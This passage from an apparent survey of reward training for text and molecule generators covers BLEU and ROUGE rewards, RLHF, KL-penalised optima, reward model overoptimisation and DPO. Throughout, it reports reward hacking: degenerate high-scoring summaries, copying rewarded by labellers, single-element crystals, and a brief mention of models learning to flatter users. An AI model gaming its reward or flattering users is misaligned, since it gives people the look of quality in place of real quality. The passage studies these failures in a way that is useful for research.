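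The developer also needs a proxy, a computable score that stands for the real goal, and models trained on new proxies keep producing outputs that, like the carbon chain, score well without meeting that goal. *Docking* programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) shows that training on a docking score alone yields greasy molecules that score well but would be useless as drugs. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) reports that a generator of crystal structures earned its stability reward by proposing crystals made of one element, until its developers penalised all such crystals. REINVENT can also use a filter against repetition. In *Scaffold Hopping with Generative Reinforcement Learning*, the filter penalises a molecule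 once its core structure has appeared more than 30 times.

Patches of this kind block the exploits developers have already seen. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays chords to a live melody. The reward favored chords that fit the melody and penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The model still learned to repeat a few simple chords. One musician complained that it kept playing the same two, which the penalty does not prevent if the chords alternate. A KL penalty was not enough to stop the repetition either.

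Wu and colleagues restored the variety by adding a discriminator like those in text GANs. Monotonous chords are easy to tell from real accompaniments, so the discriminator complements the reward for fit. In a test with 12 experienced musicians, the new version scored significantly higher than the earlier reward-trained one for adapting quickly and for giving them a sense of control.

Developers can also replace hand-written rules with a model that predicts human ratings. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano model to maximize predicted ratings of how enjoyable a recording is. In a study with 14 listeners, the listeners' ratings rose by about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. But the predictor often rated the generated music above recordings by famous pianists. When Jonason and colleagues trained five times as long without a KL penalty, the predicted ratings rose further,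 but the music lost most of its variety.

Finally, the developer needs a simulator of the setting where the output will be used. Li and colleagues used another copy of the chatbot, which, unlike human users, would not lose interest and leave. For a molecule, the simulator is usually a model that predicts the result of a laboratory test, and its predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike any in its training data. Reward training tends to lead the generator to these molecules if their predicted scores are high. Medina and Janet reduced the problem by including the predictor's uncertainty in the score, or by giving molecules with uncertain predictions less weight in the updates. The share of apparent successes that were real rose from 50% to 75%.

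A slow, accurate simulation can also correct a fast prediction. Klähn and colleagues trained REINVENT with a fast prediction of how strongly a molecule binds, then calculated the binding of 100 selected molecules with a detailed physical simulation and retrained the predictor on the results. Repeating this for about 5,500 molecules took some 46,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer. Chatbot developers can't calculate a person's answers from physics, so they can check a simulated user only against real people, whose time is expensive and who may lose interest after a few turns.

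## Training on automatic metrics: results and doubts, 2016 to 2021

Training on BLEU usually raises BLEU scores. From 2016, several teams asked human raters whether the outputs had also improved, and the answers varied by task and by the size of the gain. A 2019 study of machine translation raised a more basic doubt when it found that giving every translation the same reward improved BLEU scores as much as using BLEU as the reward.

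### What BLEU and ROUGE count

For a single reference, the BLEU score of a translation is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\,\big(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\big)^{1/4},$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the translation and $r$ that of the reference. The first factor penalises short outputs, which could otherwise score well by containing only a few safe words. A translation half as long as its reference keeps only 37% of its score.

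ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference summary appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Later studies often combine this recall with precision, the share of the output that appears in the reference, so that padding a summary lowers its score.

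Both metrics ignore meaning. In *ROUGE*, Lin gives the example of the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L does score the first higher (0.75 to 0.5). But neither metric distinguishes a good synonym from a wrong word, and leaving out a "not" lowers a long sentence's score very little.

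### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes one of the first large tests of reward training. The Google researchers trained models on likelihood until they stopped improving, then continued with a mixed objective:

$$O_{\text{mixed}} = 0.017\, O_{\text{likelihood}} + O_{\text{reward}}.$$

BLEU works poorly on single sentences because a sentence without a matching four-word sequence scores zero. The researchers therefore used GLEU, which pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. For each source sentence, they drew 15 translations and used the average reward of those translations as the baseline.

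For English to French, this raised the BLEU score of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, the score rose by about 0.4 on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data. The French gain partly overlapped with the gain from better decoding. When beam search ranked translations by probability alone, reward training added 1.7 points on the French development data. It added only 0.8 after the researchers adjusted the ranking for length and for how much of the source a translation covered.

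Human raters then scored 500 French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They compared two ensembles, each combining eight models:

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Likelihood training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Likelihood, then reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

The researchers suggested that the sample was too small, that raters could not notice a gain of only 0.81 BLEU, or that BLEU does not match what raters value. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

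The test can't separate these explanations. Ratings rose by about 0.18 per BLEU point from the phrase-based system to the likelihood-trained one. At that rate, reward training should have added about 0.14, a gain that a test on 500 sentences could easily miss.

A more recent experiment also suggests that the size of a metric gain affects whether raters notice it. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, rewarded translation models with two learned estimates of quality and measured the results with chrF++, a separate metric that counts shared character sequences. Raters compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ rose by 3.94, they preferred the reward-trained model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. They had no significant preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish,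 where chrF++ rose by less than 2. Shen and colleagues' raters had likewise noticed the large gain from minimum risk training in Chinese to English translation.

### A summariser that scored well and read badly

The mismatch was plain in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They started from a likelihood-trained model and applied self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

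| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores produced the least readable summaries, and raters also found them less relevant. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One about a Formula 1 race ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article. Common words such as "in" and "and" probably appear in the reference, so adding them can raise the score even when they don't form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, nearly all summaries ran to the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

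Their repair was a mixed loss like Google's:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\, L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{likelihood}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

Because $\gamma$ also has to make up for the different sizes of the two losses, the weight on likelihood is not necessarily as negligible as it looks. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that a likelihood-trained model gives a reasonable measure of fluency, which ROUGE does not capture. The mixed model kept less than half of the gain in ROUGE-L but got the best ratings on both scales, though its lead over the likelihood-trained model was small.

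The likelihood term restored fluency but not accuracy, because neither part of the loss measures factual accuracy. In the Formula 1 example, the mixed model's output was fluent but included the claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not support.

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the mixed loss for the same reason. It added rewards for covering important information and for entailment, which means that one text follows logically from another. The combination did better than a ROUGE reward alone on four automatic measures, and human judges found its summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier system trained with maximum likelihood.

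Training on a metric sometimes improved human ratings too. In *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a model trained on GLEU, a metric for corrected sentences, beat its likelihood-trained counterpart on both GLEU and human ratings. This GLEU differs from Google's metric of the same name because it takes the uncorrected sentence into account. Its scores agreed closely with human ratings of the systems in the study. Correcting a sentence also leaves far less freedom than summarising an article, so overlap with a reference is probably a better guide to quality for corrections.

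### A constant reward that did as well as BLEU

In all these studies, the authors assumed that a rise in the metric came from the reward. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) questioned this assumption with simulations and a translation experiment.

Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715. They took the starting probabilities from a real translation model and designated one token as correct. Sampling that token gave a reward of 2, sampling one of the ten initially most probable tokens gave 1, and sampling any other token gave 0. They then ran REINFORCE with a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one.

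The correct token became the top choice if it started in second place, but if it started third or fourth, it had not reached the top after 100,000 updates. From lower ranks, its probability hardly rose even after a million. Sampling causes this, because the model draws a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 only about once in 1,000 attempts. Meanwhile, it keeps drawing the likely tokens, and their smaller rewards make them likelier still. Minimum risk training showed much the same pattern.

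In the real translation model, the reference token was already the top choice in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the others, it ranked fourth or lower. The simulations suggest that reward training would fail to correct the top choice when the reference token ranked third or lower, which happened in more than a sixth of all contexts.

Choshen and colleagues then trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they used a constant reward of 1 for every token instead, the score rose to 30.72.

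This is surprising because a constant reward has no average effect. For a single choice of token, REINFORCE changes the score $\theta_i$ that the network gives to token $i$ in proportion to

$$r\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i = y] - P_i\big),$$

where $y$ is the sampled token and the bracketed 1 applies only if $i$ is that token. Suppose the top token has a probability of 90% and the reward is always 1. Nine times in ten the model samples this token, and its score rises by 0.1 units. One time in ten it samples another, and the score falls by 0.9 units. The average change is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$.

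But individual updates differ from the average. In about nine of ten such contexts, the distribution gets slightly sharper, and in the other it gets much flatter. A translation model is seldom trained on the same context more than a few times, so most contexts get only the small sharpening updates. Longer training does not necessarily reverse them, because the expected size of an update shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1. A distribution that by chance puts nearly all its probability on one token therefore tends to stay that way for a long time.

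Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect. In their simulations, one update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the translation model, training on BLEU lowered it from 3.45 to 2.82. They connected the effect with Caccia and colleagues' finding that lowering a model's temperature to sharpen its distribution can match the apparent gains of text GANs.

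An ordinary BLEU reward has a constant part too, because even poor translations usually score above zero. This part only sharpens the model's output distribution, and subtracting a baseline removes it. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline in their translation experiment, the model no longer improved, which suggests the constant part had produced the gain.

They also proved that minimum risk training does not maximise expected reward. In an example with three possible outputs and one adjustable parameter, expected reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295.

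### The same test on unfamiliar text

Choshen and colleagues used the same collection of text for likelihood training and reinforcement learning. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) also tests a change of domain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU as the reward to train two models on German to English translation of transcribed talks from the IWSLT14 collection. One model had already learned from these talks through likelihood training, and the other from WMT15, a collection for news translation. The table gives BLEU scores on unseen talks, with a beam size of five.

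| Further training on the talks | Model trained on talks | Model trained on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, minus the average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Best policy gradient | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | | 29.38 |

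The constant reward brought no real improvement in either case. It made the WMT15 model's translations worse at the normal learning rate, and the 20.35 in the table is apparently the score from before this training. At a tenth of that rate, the constant reward raised the score by 0.09 on average. Yet it sharpened the WMT15 model more than any informative reward did, more than doubling the average probability of the top token, so sharpening alone was not enough to improve these translations.

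Training with informative rewards raised BLEU by up to 4.5 points with a policy gradient and up to 6.7 with minimum risk training. Subtracting the average reward added almost 2 points in these experiments, although it had prevented the model from learning in those of Choshen and colleagues. Minimum risk training, which has a built-in baseline, scored highest among the reward methods in both columns, so its theoretical flaw did little harm.

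Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the temperature at which the model sampled during training. On familiar talks, a temperature of 1.2 sharpened the model much less than 0.8 did, but the final scores were nearly the same (34.15 and 34.26). The higher temperature also moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, an improvement that had seemed almost impossible in simulation. The simulations may have been too pessimistic because they treated each context separately. In a real network the contexts share parameters, so a reward earned in one sentence can also improve others.

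The temperature results for the WMT15 model fit the sharpening account better, because the lower temperature gave both the sharper model and the better score (23.82 against 21.58). Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to wide exploration being less useful when the material is new to the model.

### When a reward has something to teach

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. On familiar text, training with a BLEU reward produced a gain of 0.42 points in Choshen and colleagues' study and between about 0.1 and 0.6 in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. The model had already learned from reference translations of this text, so scores computed from the same references could add little information. On the unfamiliar talks, the scores provided information about translations the model had not been trained on, and the gains were about ten times as large.

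The two studies still differ on the constant reward for familiar text, which gained 0.41 points in one and 0.01 in the other. They used different data, learning rates and ways of computing the reward, and neither shows which of these differences mattered. With gains this small, a developer should run a constant reward as a control before attributing any improvement to the real reward.

Even on the new domain, supervised fine-tuning worked better than training on any reward. It gained 9.0 points, while the best policy gradient method gained half as much and minimum risk training about three quarters as much. This is expected because a reference translation contains more information than a score computed from it. Rewards are useful in practice when someone can score translations but nobody has written references.

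The model also has to produce some good outputs for the reward to reinforce. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that all their methods would fail from a random start, as plain REINFORCE had for Ranzato and colleagues. A weak model has more to learn but is less likely to sample good outputs. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that the languages with the weakest starting models tend to gain most. In their results, however, gains tended to be larger where the starting score was higher (a rank correlation of 0.67 over 12 languages, excluding Traditional Chinese, which their model confused with Simplified Chinese). Scores in different languages are hard to compare, so this is weak evidence for either view.

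### Metric rewards since 2021

Stronger models have made even BLEU more useful as a reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it to train language models to follow general instructions, with references written partly by people and partly by other language models. The average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. The model scored 40.0 after supervised fine-tuning on the same references, and 45.9 when the reward came from a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which reply people prefer.

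Chang and colleagues trained models with random rewards as a control, much like the constant reward. This moved the 7-billion-parameter model only to 35.3 and lowered a 3-billion-parameter model from 30.1 to 25.8, although random rewards have improved some models in mathematics. The gain from BLEU therefore depended on what BLEU measures.

The evidence from human judges is weaker. Two of the study's co-authors compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written each one. One co-author judged the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good as the other in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. For a third model, from a different family, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher than training with the BLEU reward (33.2 against 32.2). Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success to better starting models, references and training methods. They also warn that BLEU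 suits mathematics poorly, because equivalent formulas can look quite different.

In translation, developers now often use learned metrics as rewards, such as COMET, a family of models trained to predict human ratings. These metrics can give a good paraphrase a high score, but a model can exploit them too. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training on COMET scores alone made BLEU fall quickly, as the model began to produce vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. The reward in the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines a learned metric with scores from a language model and a check on important terms. It also penalises repetition, which tended to appear late in training.

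Long training can also fail when the metric stops distinguishing between outputs. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. For Tibetan, the rewards for the sampled translations became almost equal, so dividing by their spread turned tiny differences into huge updates. After 10,000 updates the chrF++ score had fallen below 2, although an earlier checkpoint had improved on the starting model.

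*Translation with Thought* fixed its reward by adding BLEU to COMET, and both scores then rose. BLEU seems to work better as a check on another metric than it did as the only reward for translation. But when both metrics are part of the reward, higher scores on them are no longer independent evidence that readers would prefer the translations.

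## Rewards learned from human judgements, 2019 to 2025

BLEU, ROUGE and the hand-written dialogue rewards were all substitutes for readers' opinions. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI began training language models on those opinions directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) focuses on tasks where good example outputs are scarce and any formula a developer could write is a poor proxy. People can often say which of two summaries is better even if they can't state a rule for it.

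Asking a person to score every output would take far too long. Ziegler and colleagues trained each model on 2 million of its own outputs but collected at most 60,000 human judgements per task. They trained a reward model to predict these judgements and used it to score all the outputs. Other researchers had already used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari games.

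### From comparisons to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose between outputs because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each output a reward $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

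where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 3 makes it 95%.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For comparisons in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training minimises

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

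This is itself a likelihood loss, since minimising it maximises the probability of the choices people made. It depends only on differences between rewards, so developers can shift all the rewards by a constant, for example to make their average zero.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent circular preferences. If a majority prefers A to B, another majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, no rewards for A, B and C can fit all three preferences. Such cycles can happen when developers pool the choices of people with different tastes.

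The full procedure normally has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example outputs with the likelihood loss.
2. Sample several outputs for each prompt, ask people to compare them, and train the reward model on the comparisons.
3. Train the fine-tuned model with a policy gradient on the reward

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $P_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from stage 1. Averaged over the model's outputs, the second term is a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Most of these studies used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model.

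Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep outputs varied and close to those on which the reward model was accurate. In some of their tasks, people judged only the style of a text, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the style tasks, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. Labellers made 5,000 judgements for each style, each time choosing the best of four continuations. People preferred the reward-trained model to the starting model in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description. For cheerfulness, they also preferred it in 77% of comparisons with a model whose reward came from a classifier of product reviews.

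The summarisation results looked even better, but the model had mostly learned to copy. After 60,000 judgements per dataset, labellers preferred the reward-trained model to a likelihood-trained one in 97% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 80% for news articles. They also preferred it to human-written summaries, in 96% and 84% of comparisons. The model took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers slightly preferred a program that copied the source's first three sentences over the model.

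The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues found no false statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries by the reward-trained model, compared with 8 of 30 by the likelihood-trained one. They also suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing between four Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The high win rates therefore show that the method produced what labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Models have since similarly learned to flatter users because users approved of it.

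### Beating a model ten times as large

Stiennon and colleagues again used Reddit posts but supervised the labelling much more closely. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When choosing between two summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The final dataset contained almost 65,000 comparisons.

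People preferred summaries from a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries in 61% of comparisons. For a likelihood-trained model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Labellers gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from a reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, 20% of those from a likelihood-trained model of the same size, and 23% of those written by the Reddit users.

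All the models chose the most probable token at each step, so decoding does not explain the difference. Stiennon and colleagues found that this method worked better than nucleus sampling or higher temperatures. Reward training led to longer summaries, and length explains some of the difference, about a third for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. After a correction for length, people still preferred the reward-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' in about 65% of comparisons.

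The advantage over a much larger model makes sense if the data were the main limit, because even a perfect imitator of Reddit users would win only half of its comparisons with them under random sampling.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether people prefer summaries that a likelihood-trained model rates as more probable. When they compared pairs of summaries from reward-trained models, people preferred the more probable one no more than half of the time. ROUGE correctly predicted their preference about half of the time, and the reward model did so 62% of the time.

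However, the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than writing examples. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for supervised fine-tuning. The likelihood-trained models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, so part of the comparison-trained models' advantage may come from better data.

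### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds, most of them from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with example replies. The reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine replies ranked by a labeller. Ranking saves reading time, because ranking nine replies provides 36 comparisons.

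Labellers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Labellers who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, against 41% of GPT-3's.

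GPT-3 was not trained on the contractors' example replies, so these figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and the reward. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning comes closer to isolating the reward's effect, and InstructGPT won 73% of those comparisons. But the reward stage used extra human data, so this study also doesn't test whether the reward helps when labelling effort is equal.

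Reward training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by adding a likelihood term for GPT-3's original training text, and labellers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without it. Google's translation researchers and Paulus and colleagues had also combined likelihood with reward, but Ouyang and colleagues did so to preserve abilities that the reward didn't measure.

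### The best possible model under a KL penalty

It is possible to write down exactly which model stage 3 aims for. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(y)] - \beta D(P \,\|\, P_0) = -\beta \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Now divide the expression $P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by its sum over all outputs, so that it becomes a probability distribution:

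$$P^*(y) = \frac{P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

As *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in a short proof, substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(P) = \beta \log Z - \beta D(P \,\|\, P^*).$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero if $P = P^*$ and negative otherwise, so $P^*$ is the unique optimum. Each output's probability under $P^*$ is its starting probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Olivecrona and colleagues used the same kind of distribution as the target for their molecules.

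In the weekend example, a specific reply gets a reward of 1 and "Not much." gets 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, each specific reply's probability is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.39, which raises their combined weight from 0.70 to 5.17. "Not much." keeps its weight of 0.30, so the total is 5.47 and the probability of "Not much." falls to $0.30/5.47$, or 5.5%.

| | Starting model | Optimum for β = 0.5 | Specific replies only |
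|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Not much." | 30% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Probability of each specific reply | 1% | 1.35% | 1.43% |
| Expected reward | 0.70 | 0.945 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Loss on the data, in nats | 3.58 | 3.88 | infinite |

Nats are the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The loss rises by 0.30 nats because the trained model is worse at predicting what people say about their weekends. A developer who looked only at the likelihood loss would conclude that training had damaged the model, although it now gives far fewer dull replies.

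As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the last column, and all 70 specific replies remain equally likely. Real reward models rarely give equally good replies identical scores, and dividing the scores by a small $\beta$ magnifies the differences. A model can therefore still lose much of its variety under a KL penalty.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the optimum is the posterior. Here the prior odds of a specific reply are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying them by 7.39 gives posterior odds of 17.2, or a probability of 94.5%.

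This interpretation separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer can train the model to approximate the posterior, or leave its parameters unchanged and filter its samples. If the outputs are bad, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and these problems need different fixes.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that reward training without the penalty makes models degenerate, while methods that approach the target by minimising a different divergence work about as well as training with the penalty. Their claim seems too strong, because the reward still determines the target, and even a perfect Bayesian update produces a bad model if the reward is bad.

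Common training programs also don't always move the model towards this optimum. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that how they use the estimate matters. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as in stage 3, gives the right gradient on average. If a program instead puts the log-ratio in the loss and differentiates it directly, the penalty's average gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline has no average effect, so the penalty only adds noise. The version popularised by GRPO also has a biased gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, the settings with unbiased gradients produced better models.

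### Pushing a learned reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties and asked labellers to judge the results. The summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

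They used reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised model to the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ for each method and each proxy. Both formulas rise, peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and has a height of $a^2/4b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

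Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues conclude that simple random noise in the proxy score cannot explain the observed fall in true quality, which needs a different kind of noise or another cause. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, picking outputs with high proxy scores would select equally for quality and noise. Half of the apparent gain would be real, and true quality would never fall. One possible cause of the fall is that reward models make larger errors on outputs unlike those they trained on.

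The KL penalty didn't help in their main test. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. The gold score rates one output at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the penalty preserved variety among outputs.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gains depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

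$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. They derive this by treating the rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the rule explained at least 97% of the variation.

Under this rule, a developer should let the model move further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Collecting more judgements of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to improve a model.

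### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for the optimum to do without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible replies. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. One can then replace $P^*$ with the model in training and fit it directly to the comparisons:

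$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is likelihood training on human choices. It needs no reward model and generates no text during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The update is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting.

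In the weekend example, the rewards differ by 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model people choose the kitchen reply over "Not much." 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO fits this rate best when it has multiplied the odds of the kitchen reply against "Not much." by $e^2$. This is the same factor as before, so with enough comparisons DPO also reduces the probability of "Not much." to 5.5%.

If people chose the kitchen reply every time, no finite difference in reward would fit their choices perfectly, and the loss would keep pushing the probability of "Not much." towards zero for any $\beta$. This can easily happen in small datasets where people judge each pair only once. A separate reward model has a similar problem, because its loss also keeps falling as the difference between the two scores grows.

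Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But DPO can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers a model's outputs, and finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

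### When judging is easier than writing

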